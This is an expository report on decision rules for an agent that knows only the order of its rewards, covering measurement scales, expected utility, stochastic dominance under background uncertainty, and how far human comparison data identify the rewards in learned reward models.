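# Decision rules for an agent that knows only the order of its rewards

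## What does it mean to know only the order of rewards?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, among options whose results depend partly on circumstances they cannot control. Its standard advice is to maximise expected utility, which means giving each possible result a number for how good it would be, weighting that number by the result's probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. This requires knowing how much better one result is than another. A patient may know that she would rather recover fully than keep a limp, and rather keep a limp than lose the leg, without knowing how the first gap compares with the second. Any numbers that put the three results in that order fit her knowledge equally well. Economists, psychologists and mathematicians have worked out which decision rules someone in her position can still use. Their answers depend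 on what "knowing only the order" means, and the phrase has more than one reading.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual way of laying out a decision problem comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Bradley (2014) illustrates it in *Decision Theory* with someone who has an appointment. If she walks, she will arrive a little late. If she takes the bus, she will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Walking and taking the bus are her *acts*. Light and heavy traffic are *states*, ways the world may be, exactly one of which is actual. Each act yields one *outcome* in each state, so the problem fits into a table with a row for each act and a column for each state. Savage called outcomes "consequences" and formally treated an act as a function from states to consequences.

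Savage also required that the desirability of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs. Bradley's example of a cold beer seems to contradict this, since the beer is welcome in the evening and unwelcome first thing in the morning. Describing outcomes more fully removes the problem, because "a cold beer in the evening" and "a cold beer at breakfast" then count as two different outcomes, each with its own place in the agent's preferences. This gives the agent one ranking of outcomes that applies in every column of the table, and much of what follows depends on that ranking.

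### Numbers that carry only order

Psychologists faced the question of what such numbers mean when they tried to measure sensations. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, appointed in 1932, debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and at the end its 19 members disagreed about as much as they had at the start. The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were arguing over the meaning of the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed and still serve every purpose they served before. These changes are called the *admissible transformations* of the scale.

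Celsius temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit by an equation of the form x′ = ax + b, where a > 0. The conversion moves the zero and changes the size of the unit but preserves ratios of differences. For example, 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second rise is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18). Ratios of the temperatures themselves change, since 40 is twice 20 but 104 is only about 1.5 times 68. An *interval scale* is a scale whose admissible transformations are exactly those of the form x′ = ax + b with a > 0.

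The hardness of minerals is Stevens's classic case of an *ordinal scale*. Here any strictly increasing function is admissible, because the numbers had no job except to put the minerals in order. The everyday case is a rating form. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, use one on which a consumer grades a product:

1 = Bad, 2 = Weak, 3 = Fair, 4 = Good, 5 = Excellent.

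The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 would work as well as 1 to 5, and so would the letters B, W, F, G and E, provided everyone remembers their order. "Good is above Fair" holds under every numbering that keeps this order. "Excellent is as far above Good as Good is above Fair" holds when the grades are numbered 1 to 5 but fails when Excellent is 100, so grades alone do not support it. Similarly, Silber and Yalonetzky (2021), in *Measuring welfare, inequality and poverty with ordinal variables*, point out that health survey answers of "bad", "medium" and "good" do not show which of the two steps is larger. As a minimum standard of consistency, they ask that any comparison between two populations give the same result on every scale that preserves the order of the answers. They call this "quite a demanding requirement" because there are so many such scales, and a comparison of averages does not meet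 it.

Let u give each outcome a number, with u(x) > u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y, and u(x) = u(y) exactly when it is indifferent between them. Then u is an *admissible scale* for that agent. If v is another admissible scale, then v(x) = φ(u(x)) for some strictly increasing function φ, because both scales put the outcomes in the same order. Conversely, applying any strictly increasing φ to u gives an admissible scale. An interval scale allows only replacements of the form φ(t) = at + b with a > 0. By Stevens's quick test, numbers do not form an interval scale if they still serve their purpose after somebody squares or cubes them.

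Stevens wrote that, strictly, nobody should take means of ordinal data, but that psychologists did so all the time and often learned something from it, and that outlawing the practice "would probably serve no good purpose". He held that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. This is a fair defence of a researcher who has reason to think that the steps on her scale are roughly equal. But that is a belief about distances, so an agent that holds it knows more than the order of its rewards.

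### Three ways for a rule to respect the order

Many decision rules reduce each row of the table to one number, a summary value, and rank the acts by it. If an act's rewards in the n states are x = (x₁, …, xₙ), its summary value is F(x). Marichal and Mesiar distinguish three requirements one might place on F when only the order of the rewards is known.

The first, *order invariance*, requires the summary value to change along with the scale:

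F(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = φ(F(x₁, …, xₙ)) for every admissible φ.

The lowest reward in a row behaves this way, since the reward that was lowest before still has the lowest number after the change. On the rating form, the summary of several grades is then also a grade.

One can ask for less and require only *preserved comparisons*: if one act has a higher summary value than another before the change of scale, it has a higher one afterwards, and ties remain ties. Formally,

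F(x) ≤ F(y) if and only if F(φ(x)) ≤ F(φ(y)).

Twice the lowest reward preserves comparisons but is not order-invariant. For a product graded Fair (3) and Excellent (5), it gives 6, which is not a grade, but it still ranks products by their lowest grade. Marichal and Mesiar show that every order-invariant F preserves comparisons, and that an F that preserves comparisons is order-invariant if it returns the common value whenever all its inputs are equal. The two demands therefore differ largely in how one writes the summary, and an agent that needs a choice but not a score can ignore the difference.

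The last demand, *independent scales*, is much stricter. It keeps the condition on comparisons but lets each state have its own transformation φᵢ. Ranking acts by their lowest reward no longer meets the demand. Suppose one act gives rewards (3, 5) in two states and another gives (4, 2). The first has the higher minimum, 3 against 2. Now renumber the first state alone, turning 3 into 0 and 4 into 1, which keeps the order within that state. The acts become (0, 5) and (1, 2), and the second has the higher minimum. A rule that meets this demand cannot use comparisons between rewards in different states, and for rewards drawn from an open interval, the only summary values left are constants and those that depend on a single state.

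Which demand fits depends on what the agent can compare. Independent scales would suit an agent that could order the outcomes within each column but couldn't tell whether arriving late in heavy traffic is better or worse than arriving early in light traffic. Savage's condition excludes such an agent, because it requires a single ranking of outcomes that holds in all states. The whole table therefore has one scale, and if the number for "a little late" changes in one column, it must change in every other column too.

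The economist Eric Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) puts the same requirement directly on choices, without any summary value. Suppose two problems have the same states, and their acts can be matched one to one in a way that preserves the order of their outcomes. Maskin requires the agent to choose matching acts in the two problems. He also applies the idea to social choice, the theory of how to combine the interests of many people, with persons in place of states. There he calls it "coordinality", which means that the social ranking does not change when the same strictly increasing function transforms everybody's utility. This use of the idea assumes that we can tell whether Ann is better off than Bob, an assumption many economists have refused to make. Comparing outcomes across states is a milder assumption, since the same agent ranks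 them all.

We call a rule *ordinal-invariant* if it ranks the acts the same way on every admissible scale, with the same scale used for all states. A rule fails this test if, for some table of rewards, applying the same strictly increasing function to every entry changes the ranking of the acts, including by making or breaking a tie. The definition constrains only the ranking, not how the rule produces it, so a rule can compare rows entry by entry without ever computing a summary value.

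### What the agent knows about the states

An agent's knowledge of its rewards is separate from its knowledge of the states. Bradley gives the usual categories for knowledge of the states. Under *certainty* the agent knows the true state. Under *risk* it knows the probabilities of the states, and under *uncertainty* it can at least form a judgement of them from its information. Under *ignorance* it knows nothing about which state obtains. He warns that authors define these categories differently.

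The term *complete ignorance* is used in more than one way. Maskin uses it, as does the rest of this report, for an agent that can list the states and the outcome of each act in each state, but has no probabilities for the states. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) calls that case "strict uncertainty" and places it third among four kinds of problem, ordered from most to least information. In the first kind, the agent has probabilities for the states, and in the second it knows only which states are more plausible than others. The paper reserves "complete ignorance" for the fourth kind, where there is no list of states and the agent knows only the set of possible outcomes for each act.

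Their example shows how much the list of states matters. Four outcomes are ranked from A, the best, to D, the worst. One act yields A in the first state and C in the second, and the other yields B in the first and D in the second. The first act is better whichever state obtains. Without the states, the agent knows only the sets of possible outcomes, {A, C} for the first act and {B, D} for the second. The first act might then yield C where the second would have yielded B, so this argument for the first act no longer holds.

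Complete ignorance is also different from thinking all states equally likely. Equal chances are still probabilities, and they depend on how finely the states are divided. With two states, heavy and light traffic, heavy traffic has a probability of one half. If we split heavy traffic into two states, one caused by roadworks and one by an accident, its probability rises to two thirds, though nobody has learned anything about the roads. Among the conditions meant to express ignorance, Maskin emphasizes most the one requiring that splitting a state in this way, with every act's outcome unchanged, make no difference to the choice.

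An agent can know the probabilities of outcomes without knowing the distances between their rewards, or the reverse. A surgeon may have good records of how often each of two operations ends in each of five grades of recovery, but no measure of how much better one grade is than another. The opposite case is common in the theory. The first half of Maskin's paper, like the work it builds on, gives the agent no probabilities but assumes an interval scale, which it gets from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Those axioms are conditions on preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. Maskin finds it "perhaps a bit odd" to rely on them in a theory that rejects the use of probabilities. In the second half he drops them, and then any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the agent's preferences as well as the original does.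 He also drops several familiar conditions, including one about adding a fixed amount of utility to every act in one state and one about averaging the utilities of two acts, because neither operation is meaningful on an ordinal scale.

### A steady act and a gamble

In an example with three states, the steady act S gives a reward of 4 in every state, while the gamble G gives 0, 5 or 9, depending on the state.

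| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Now replace every entry by its square root, which is a strictly increasing change for numbers that are not negative.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 2.24 | 3 |

Both tables put the four outcomes in the same order. On the rating form, S always ends in Fair, while G ends in Bad, Good or Excellent. An agent that knows only this has no reason to write down the first table rather than the second, but the gaps between rewards differ. In the first table, G's best reward is 5 above the steady reward of S and its worst is 4 below. In the second, G's best is 1 above and its worst is 2 below, so the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Comparing S and G state by state does not settle the choice either, because G is worse in state 1 and better in states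 2 and 3.

If an agent takes S on one table and G on the other, its decision depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. One such pair of tables is enough to show that a rule is not ordinal-invariant, but proving that a rule is ordinal-invariant requires an argument that covers every increasing change of scale. Which rules make the same choice on any two tables that agree in order?

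## Why does expected utility need more than an order?

Suppose the three states in the example of S and G are equally likely. The steady act S has an expected reward of 4, and the gamble G has an expected reward of (0 + 5 + 9)/3, or 4.67, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes G. If we replace every reward with its square root, S has an expected reward of 2 and G has (0 + 2.24 + 3)/3, or 1.75, so the agent takes S. The choice changes even though the probabilities and the order of the outcomes stay the same, so expected utility is not ordinal-invariant.

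### How the square root reverses the choice

The square root is a *concave* function. Its graph bends downwards, so each further unit of reward adds less to the root than the unit before it. For any strictly concave φ and any reward X that can take more than one value, Jensen's inequality states that

E[φ(X)] < φ(E[X]),

where E stands for the expected value. The root of G's mean is √4.67, or 2.16, but the mean of its roots is only 1.75. S has no spread, so the root of its mean and the mean of its roots are both 2. The loss from the spread is enough to take G from above S to below it. A convex function, whose graph bends upwards, has the opposite effect. If we square the rewards instead, G has a mean of 35.3 against 16 for S. Han (2014), in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*, uses the convex case of the inequality as a one-line proof that expected utility does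 not respect order.

We can also write down which scales favour which act. In terms of the grades on the rating form, G has the higher expected utility when

[u(Good) − u(Fair)] + [u(Excellent) − u(Fair)] > u(Fair) − u(Bad).

The left side is 1 + 5 = 6 on the first scale and 0.24 + 1 = 1.24 after square roots. The right side is 4 on the first scale and 2 after square roots. The order of the grades makes all these differences positive but doesn't determine which side is larger. Changing the zero and the unit of the scale multiplies both sides by the same positive number, so an interval scale is enough to settle the choice.

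### How an agent could come to have distances

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 how such distances can come out of preferences. Their theorem concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, and it assumes four things about the ranking:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
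- *Continuity*: if M lies between a worse lottery L and a better lottery N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: its preference between L and M stays the same if we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

If all four axioms hold, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. To construct it, we assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, every other outcome x is as good as some lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, so we set u(x) = p. By independence, we can then replace each outcome in any lottery with its equivalent lottery over the best and worst outcomes. The result is a lottery over only those two outcomes, and its probability of yielding the best one equals the original lottery's expected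 utility. The agent prefers the lottery for which this probability is higher.

Under this construction, the two tables for S and G describe agents with different preferences over gambles. Suppose one agent considers Fair as good as a 44 per cent chance of Excellent (with Bad otherwise), and Good as good as a 56 per cent chance. Its utilities are those of the first table divided by 9, so G is as good as a 52 per cent chance of Excellent and S as good as a 44 per cent chance. A second agent considers Fair as good as a 67 per cent chance of Excellent and Good as good as a 75 per cent chance. Its utilities are those of the square-root table divided by 3, so G is as good as a 58 per cent chance of Excellent and S as good as a 67 per cent chance. The two agents rank the four grades identically but can reasonably choose differently between S and G.

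The scale is unique except for its zero and unit. Suppose u and v both represent the agent's preferences by their expected values, and outcome x is as good as a chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. Then

u(x) = p·u(best) + (1 − p)·u(worst) and v(x) = p·v(best) + (1 − p)·v(worst).

The same p appears in both equations because it comes from the agent's preferences. Both functions therefore increase linearly with p, so v = au + b for some a > 0.

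A ranking of lotteries is itself an order. If no lottery has negative expected utility, squaring every expected utility leaves the ranking unchanged, but the squares are not expected values of any numbers attached to outcomes. The distances between the utilities of outcomes come from requiring the expected-value form and from ranking lotteries, which are a much larger set than the outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the agent already has these preferences. The patient with the injured leg may be unable to say how high the chance of full recovery must be for her to risk losing the leg rather than keep a limp. Her preferences then violate the completeness axiom. If she can name that chance, she knows more than the order of her outcomes.

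The axioms also give no reason to choose one answer over another. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) considers someone who cares only about saving lives and always prefers to save more. The axioms commit her to maximising the expected value of some increasing function of the number of lives saved, but they do not limit how sharply that function bends. She can therefore satisfy all the axioms and still prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

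### What all admissible scales agree on

Some choices come out the same whatever the distances are, and a rearrangement of expected utility shows which ones. List the possible outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₘ. The utility of any outcome is the utility of the worst one plus all the steps that lead up to it, so an act's expected utility is

u(x₁) + Σⱼ [u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁)] × P(the act yields xⱼ or better),

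where j runs from 2 to m. Each step counts in proportion to the chance of getting at least that far. For S and G, the steps and chances are as follows.

| Level reached | Step, first scale | Step, square roots | Chance under S | Chance under G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or better | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Good or better | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Excellent | 4 | 0.76 | 0 | 1/3 |

On the first scale, G's expected utility is 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 4.67, as before.

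Changing the utility scale changes the steps between levels but not the chances of reaching them. The steps can be any positive numbers, because any positive steps preserve the order. Suppose act A has at least as high a chance as act B of reaching each level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Then A has the higher expected utility on every scale that preserves the order, because each term in the sum is at least as large for A as for B, and at least one is larger.

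Now suppose instead that A has a lower chance than B of reaching some level. We can make the step up to that level equal to 1 and the other steps so small that they add up to less than the gap between the two chances. Then B has the higher expected utility. So A beats B on every admissible scale if and only if A's chance of reaching each level is at least as high as B's, and higher for at least one. This relation is called *first-order stochastic dominance*. In *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, the economists Manski and Tetenov (2023) trace the result to 1960s work by Quirk and Saposnik, Hadar and Russell, and Hanoch and Levy on choices among risky incomes.

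Stochastic dominance is easier to satisfy than being at least as good in every state. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads, the other pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The first ticket does better on heads, so the second is not at least as good in every state. But both offer a half chance of at least $1, and only the second offers any chance of $2, so the second stochastically dominates the first. If we care only about the payoffs and their probabilities, we can swap heads and tails on one ticket without changing its worth, and then the $2 ticket is at least as good however the coin lands.

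Dominance doesn't require numerical values for outcomes. In another of Tarsney's examples, one option yields the lowest of three ranks with probability 0.3 and the middle with 0.7, while the other yields the middle with probability 0.7 and the highest with 0.3. The ranks have no distances between them, so neither option has an expected value, but the second dominates the first. He knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice in philosophy or economics that permits choosing a dominated option.

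### How much dominance leaves open

Neither S nor G dominates the other. S is certain to reach at least Fair, while G has only a two-thirds chance of doing so, but G also has a two-thirds chance of reaching Good, which S never does. S therefore has the higher expected utility on some admissible scales, and G has it on others.

Counting gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Suppose there are two acts and n equally likely states, all 2n rewards are different, and the rewards are listed from best to worst. One act dominates the other if, at every point down the list, at least as many of the rewards so far belong to it as to the other. If every arrangement is equally likely, a given act dominates with probability 1/(n + 1), so the chance that either does is 2/(n + 1). That is one half with three states, one fifth with nine, and one fiftieth with 99. Actual options are not random lists,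 and some are plainly better than others, but describing the possible results in finer detail will often leave fewer choices settled.

Han calls this incompleteness a "huge disadvantage" and considers filling the gaps by a vote. When the states are equally likely, the vote compares the two acts' worst rewards, then their second-worst rewards, and so on, and the act that wins more comparisons wins the vote. The result depends only on the order of the rewards, but Han found that such votes can produce cycles. With three equally likely states, let A yield 1, 6 and 8, B yield 2, 4 and 9, and C yield 3, 5 and 7. B beats A on the worst and best rewards, C beats B on the worst and middle ones, and A beats C on the middle and best ones.

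An agent could avoid such circles by giving each act a single value that respects dominance, such as its median reward. Manski and Tetenov think it evident that evaluations of uncertain results should respect dominance, but see no compelling reason to consider only the mean. The agent could instead judge each act by its mean reward on the scale least favourable to that act. Both methods rely on a principle beyond what all scales agree on.

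### Can background uncertainty settle more cases?

Tarsney proposes that stochastic dominance is the only requirement, so an option is permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. He argues that this rule is less permissive than it seems, because large uncertainties about the rest of the world make many more options dominant than we would expect.

Tarsney's argument starts from the fact that a choice often affects only part of what the agent cares about. Someone choosing a pension fund cares about her total wealth at retirement, which is the value of the fund plus everything else she owns. Tarsney calls the value of everything else the *background payoff*. For an agent that cares about the total value in the world, the background payoff is all the value its choice does not affect, and the agent is very uncertain how much that is.

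Take a gamble that saves two lives with probability one half and causes one death with probability one half. The alternative is to do nothing. Considered alone, neither option dominates. Now ask how likely each is to bring the total to at least some level x. The gamble helps if the background falls short of x by no more than 2 and the gamble succeeds. It hurts if the background reaches x by a margin of less than 1 and the gamble fails. Since the background is independent of the gamble, the gamble raises the chance of reaching x when

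½ P(x − 2 ≤ background < x) > ½ P(x ≤ background < x + 1).

The left interval is twice as long as the right one. If the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3, the left side is larger for every x, apart from borderline cases, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

This needs a widely spread background that is independent of the choice and whose density falls off no faster than exponentially in its tails, the regions far from the centre. A normal distribution does not qualify, however wide it is, because the ratio between its densities at two points a fixed distance apart grows without limit further out. Far down in the lower tail, the short interval on the right therefore has more probability than the long one on the left.

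Tarsney calculates how strict these demands are when the background has exponential tails and a 95 per cent probability of lying within 500 lives of its centre. Suppose an option causes one death with probability one half and saves two lives with probability p. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing when p exceeds 0.25, and dominates doing nothing when p exceeds about 0.2523. If success would save 2,000 lives, the expected value is higher once p exceeds 0.00025, but dominance requires a p of about 0.003, more than ten times as much. Dominance is therefore almost as demanding as expected value for ordinary gambles, but allows more freedom when an option offers a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

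Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove a general version of the result. Whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, there is independent noise that, when added to both, makes the first dominate the second. The noise need not be enormous. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 makes taking the bet dominate refusing it.

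These results need more than an order to recover expected value. Their principle uses only order, but they also assume that payoffs add up, and addition requires a scale. If the amounts added to the background are 0, 4, 5 and 9, G has the higher mean, and enough suitable noise makes it dominate S. If they are 0, 2, 2.24 and 3, S has the higher mean, and enough suitable noise makes it dominate G. An agent that knows only the order of the grades cannot tell which case it is in.

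Tarsney states the assumption openly. He points out that the additive scale can come from an order if the agent ranks combinations of a payoff from its choice and a background payoff. Under suitable conditions, that ranking fixes the scale up to its zeros and a common unit. The agent would have to know, for example, whether a rise from Bad to Fair makes up for a larger loss in the background payoff than a rise from Fair to Good does. As with lotteries, the agent gets the distances between outcomes by ranking a richer set than the outcomes alone.

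Tarsney uses the story of Methuselah to argue that, on an additive scale, the number of happy beings in distant galaxies can bear on whether to take a risk here, even though this may seem absurd. Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems permissible. Then suppose a box will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any total he might care about, and Tarsney thinks he clearly ought to take it. For a utilitarian, it makes no difference whether the years are Methuselah's own or belong to strangers far away. The example is persuasive for agents that value a single total, but an agent that doubts whether its reasons add up to one can accept the verdict about Methuselah and reject the extension to its own case.

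A more technical worry concerns the tails, because dominance must hold at every level, including levels the agent will almost certainly never reach. In the $12 bet, Pomatto and colleagues use noise that is 99 per cent normal, and the remaining 1 per cent supplies the thick tails without which the result fails. The verdict therefore depends on extreme possibilities about which the agent has little evidence. Tarsney replies that an agent unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates, and the average has thick tails if any candidate does. This argument doesn't show that the noise is spread widely enough, so for that he relies on our uncertainty about the size of the universe and the number of beings in it. He concedes that an infinite universe would require a way of comparing infinite worlds, and that there is no agreed way yet.

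Tarsney also expects some readers to object that his theory demands too much. If the background is uncertain by about a billion lives, an agent may have to give up saving one life for certain in favour of a roughly one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomical good. Tarsney accepts this because he finds the case for dominance much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles. Lauwers and Vallentyne object to dominance itself when expected payoffs are infinite. They describe a gamble that dominates two others but is dominated by the average of those two, and they find it implausible that an average could be better than both of the gambles it averages. Tarsney replies that this is a natural result of infinite expectations. The objection does not arise for an agent that knows only the order of its rewards, because such an agent cannot average payoffs.

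### Treating unknown states as equally likely

An agent under complete ignorance might treat all states as equally likely because it has no reason to think one more likely than another. This is the *principle of insufficient reason*, or Laplace criterion. It ranks acts by the sum of their utilities over the states, which gives the same ranking as expected utility with equal probabilities. The calculation for S and G at the start of this section therefore also applies this principle, and the square root reverses this ranking too.

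The mathematician John Milnor derived the principle from four axioms, in a result that Maskin restates. The first three are that the agent's choices must come from a single ranking of the acts, that an act that is better in every state must rank higher, and that the labels of the states must not matter. The distances enter through the fourth, which requires that adding a fixed amount of utility to every act in one state not change the choice.

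A short argument with two states shows how these assumptions lead to sums. Take the acts (1, 5) and (4, 2), which both sum to 6. If we add 1 to both rewards in the first state, the acts become (2, 5) and (5, 2). These differ only in the labels of the states, so the agent must be indifferent between them, and hence between the original acts. If we square the rewards, which preserves their order, the original acts become (1, 25) and (16, 4). Their sums are 26 and 20, so they no longer tie. Adding 1 in the first state raised one reward from 1 to 2 and the other from 4 to 5. On the squared scale, these increases become unequal, from 1 to 4 and from 16 to 25. An agent that knows only the order cannot tell whether it has added the same amount to both acts.

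Maskin also gives his own axioms for the principle. They replace the demand about fixed amounts with one that refers only to order, namely that adding states in which two acts have equally good outcomes should not affect the choice between them. Using a continuity condition, he first proves that the agent ranks acts by the sum of g(u) over the states, for some increasing function g. He then uses the interval scale to show that g is a straight line. Maskin acknowledges that this last step fails without an interval scale. In that case g could be the square root, the square or any other continuous increasing function, and choosing one amounts to choosing a scale.

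Splitting a state changed the probabilities in the traffic example, and it can also reverse the choice. If we split state 1 of the original table into two, S yields 4 in all four states and G yields 0, 0, 5 and 9. G's mean falls from 4.67 to 3.5, so S now has the higher mean even on the scale that had favoured G.

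## When does the evidence fix only the order of an agent's rewards?

An agent that maximises expected utility needs to know the distances between its rewards, and whether it does depends on how it learned them. Designers can rarely write down a number for every outcome, so they often give an artificial agent a *reward model*, a function fitted to human judgements that assigns numbers to outcomes. Several reward functions may explain the same judgements, just as several utility functions may explain the purchases from which an economist infers a shopper's utilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts. A source of evidence fixes only the order of the rewards if the group contains every increasing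 rescaling of the true ones.

### Comparisons without errors

If a judge compares outcomes two at a time and never makes a mistake, her answers fix only the order of the rewards. She gives the same answers for three outcomes with rewards 0, 1 and 2 as for three with rewards 0, 1 and 8. Asking her again doesn't help, because she would give the same answers.

She reveals more if she compares sequences of outcomes whose rewards add up. For example, she might compare getting the middle outcome twice with getting the lowest and then the highest. On the first scale both sequences total 2, so she is indifferent, but on the second the totals are 2 and 8, so she prefers the lowest followed by the highest. Skalse and colleagues study errorless comparisons between stretches of behaviour, where later rewards may count for less. They show that in some environments these comparisons fix the rewards up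 to their unit, while in others any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero fits equally well. The extra information comes from the assumption that rewards add up, which also supplied the distances in Tarsney's argument about background payoffs.

### Grades

The judge could instead grade each outcome from Bad to Excellent. As Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, a comparison of two responses from a language model does not show whether both are good or both are poor. Grades do, and if the judge applies one standard throughout, they also put responses to different questions in a single order. They still do not show how much better one response is than another.

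Viano and colleagues nevertheless estimate the difference between two true rewards from the difference between their ratings. When the average squared error of this estimate is small, their algorithms need far less data than algorithms that use comparisons alone. They also prove that some inaccuracy in the ratings does little harm. They think it is reasonable to assume the error is small when a fairly reliable evaluator, such as GPT-4, supplied the ratings.

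An evaluator can rank responses correctly but misjudge how much better one is than another. If it numbers the grades 1 to 5 when Excellent is really worth 100, comparing single responses will never reveal the mistake, even if every comparison is correct, because the grades are still in the right order.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Real judges are inconsistent. They may choose differently when they see the same pair twice, and they do so more often when the two options are close. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses this inconsistency to measure distances. It assumes that the judge chooses x over y with probability

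P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The probability is one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. For the two scales above, the model predicts these frequencies.

| Choice | Rewards 0, 1, 2 | Rewards 0, 1, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle over lowest | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Highest over middle | 73.1% | 99.91% |
| Highest over lowest | 88.1% | 99.97% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the frequencies differ, so we can use the frequencies to tell which scale is right. To recover a gap from a frequency p, we take the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For 73.1 per cent, the odds are 2.72 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.

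Comparisons with this kind of noise therefore leave less ambiguity about the rewards than errorless comparisons do, as Skalse and colleagues prove. They caution that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Large gaps are especially hard to measure, because telling a gap of 7 from a gap of 8 means distinguishing about nine reversals in 10,000 choices from about three.

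*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple justification for the Bradley–Terry model. Each time the judge looks at an option, she perceives its reward plus a random error, and she chooses the option that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, her choice frequencies are exactly those of the model. Normally distributed errors give a different *link*, the function that turns a difference in reward into a choice frequency.

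The inferred distances between rewards depend on the link. Under the Bradley–Terry link, frequencies of 73.1 and 99.91 per cent mean that one gap is seven times the other. Under the normal link, it is about five times the other. Comparing the highest outcome with the lowest can help decide between the links, because the gap between them must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. If both smaller gaps give 73.1 per cent, the Bradley–Terry link predicts 88.1 per cent for the comparison of highest with lowest, and the normal link predicts 89.1 per cent.

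A known link does not fix the zero of the scale, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged. The unit is also a convention, because if the rewards and the errors were both twice as large, the judge would make the same choices equally often. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that differences between scores follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. With a known link, the evidence therefore supports an interval scale.

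### When nobody knows the link

If each pair of options can have its own kind of noise, choice frequencies do not reveal even the order. Suppose x seems better than y by 1 on 80 per cent of occasions, and y seems better by 9 on the other 20 per cent. On average y is better by 1, but the judge chooses x four times out of five. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) write in *Time Will Tell* that we can learn nothing about preferences from choices without assumptions about the noise, a point they call well known but rarely stated.

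They show that response times can replace some of these assumptions, because people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference. If y were better, the judge in the example would choose it quickly on the rare occasions when she chose it. So if her choices of y are slow enough compared with her choices of x, x must be at least as good as y. The test is whether, by every time t, the share of her y choices that she has completed is at most p/(1 − p) times the share of her x choices that she has completed, where p is the frequency with which she chooses x. This test recovers an order without any assumption about the shape of the noise.

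The evidence fixes much more than the order of the rewards when all pairs share the same link. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) considers judges who compare a language model's responses to the same prompt. He assumes that how often they prefer one response to another depends only on the gap in reward, through a link that is the same for every prompt and pair but need not be known.

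Let r be the true reward function, and suppose that another function q, with a link of its own, fits all the frequencies equally well. If the links are strictly increasing, a higher frequency means a larger gap on both scales. The true gap is therefore some increasing function m of the gap according to q:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = m(q(x, y) − q(x, y′)).

Now take three responses to one prompt. If q puts the first above the second by u and the second above the third by v, it must put the first above the third by u + v. The true gaps have to add up in the same way, so

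m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting v = u gives m(2u) = 2m(u), and repeating the step gives m(ru) = r m(u) for every positive whole number r, and then for every positive fraction. Because m is increasing, the same holds for every positive real r, so m(u) = au for some positive a. The function q therefore equals the true reward up to a choice of unit, which is the same for all prompts, and a choice of zero, which can differ between prompts.

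Suppose judges compare nine responses and prefer each to the one just below it with the same frequency. If the same strictly increasing function links reward differences to preference frequencies for every pair, the eight reward gaps between neighboring responses must be equal. The gap between the highest and lowest responses is then eight times the gap between neighbors.

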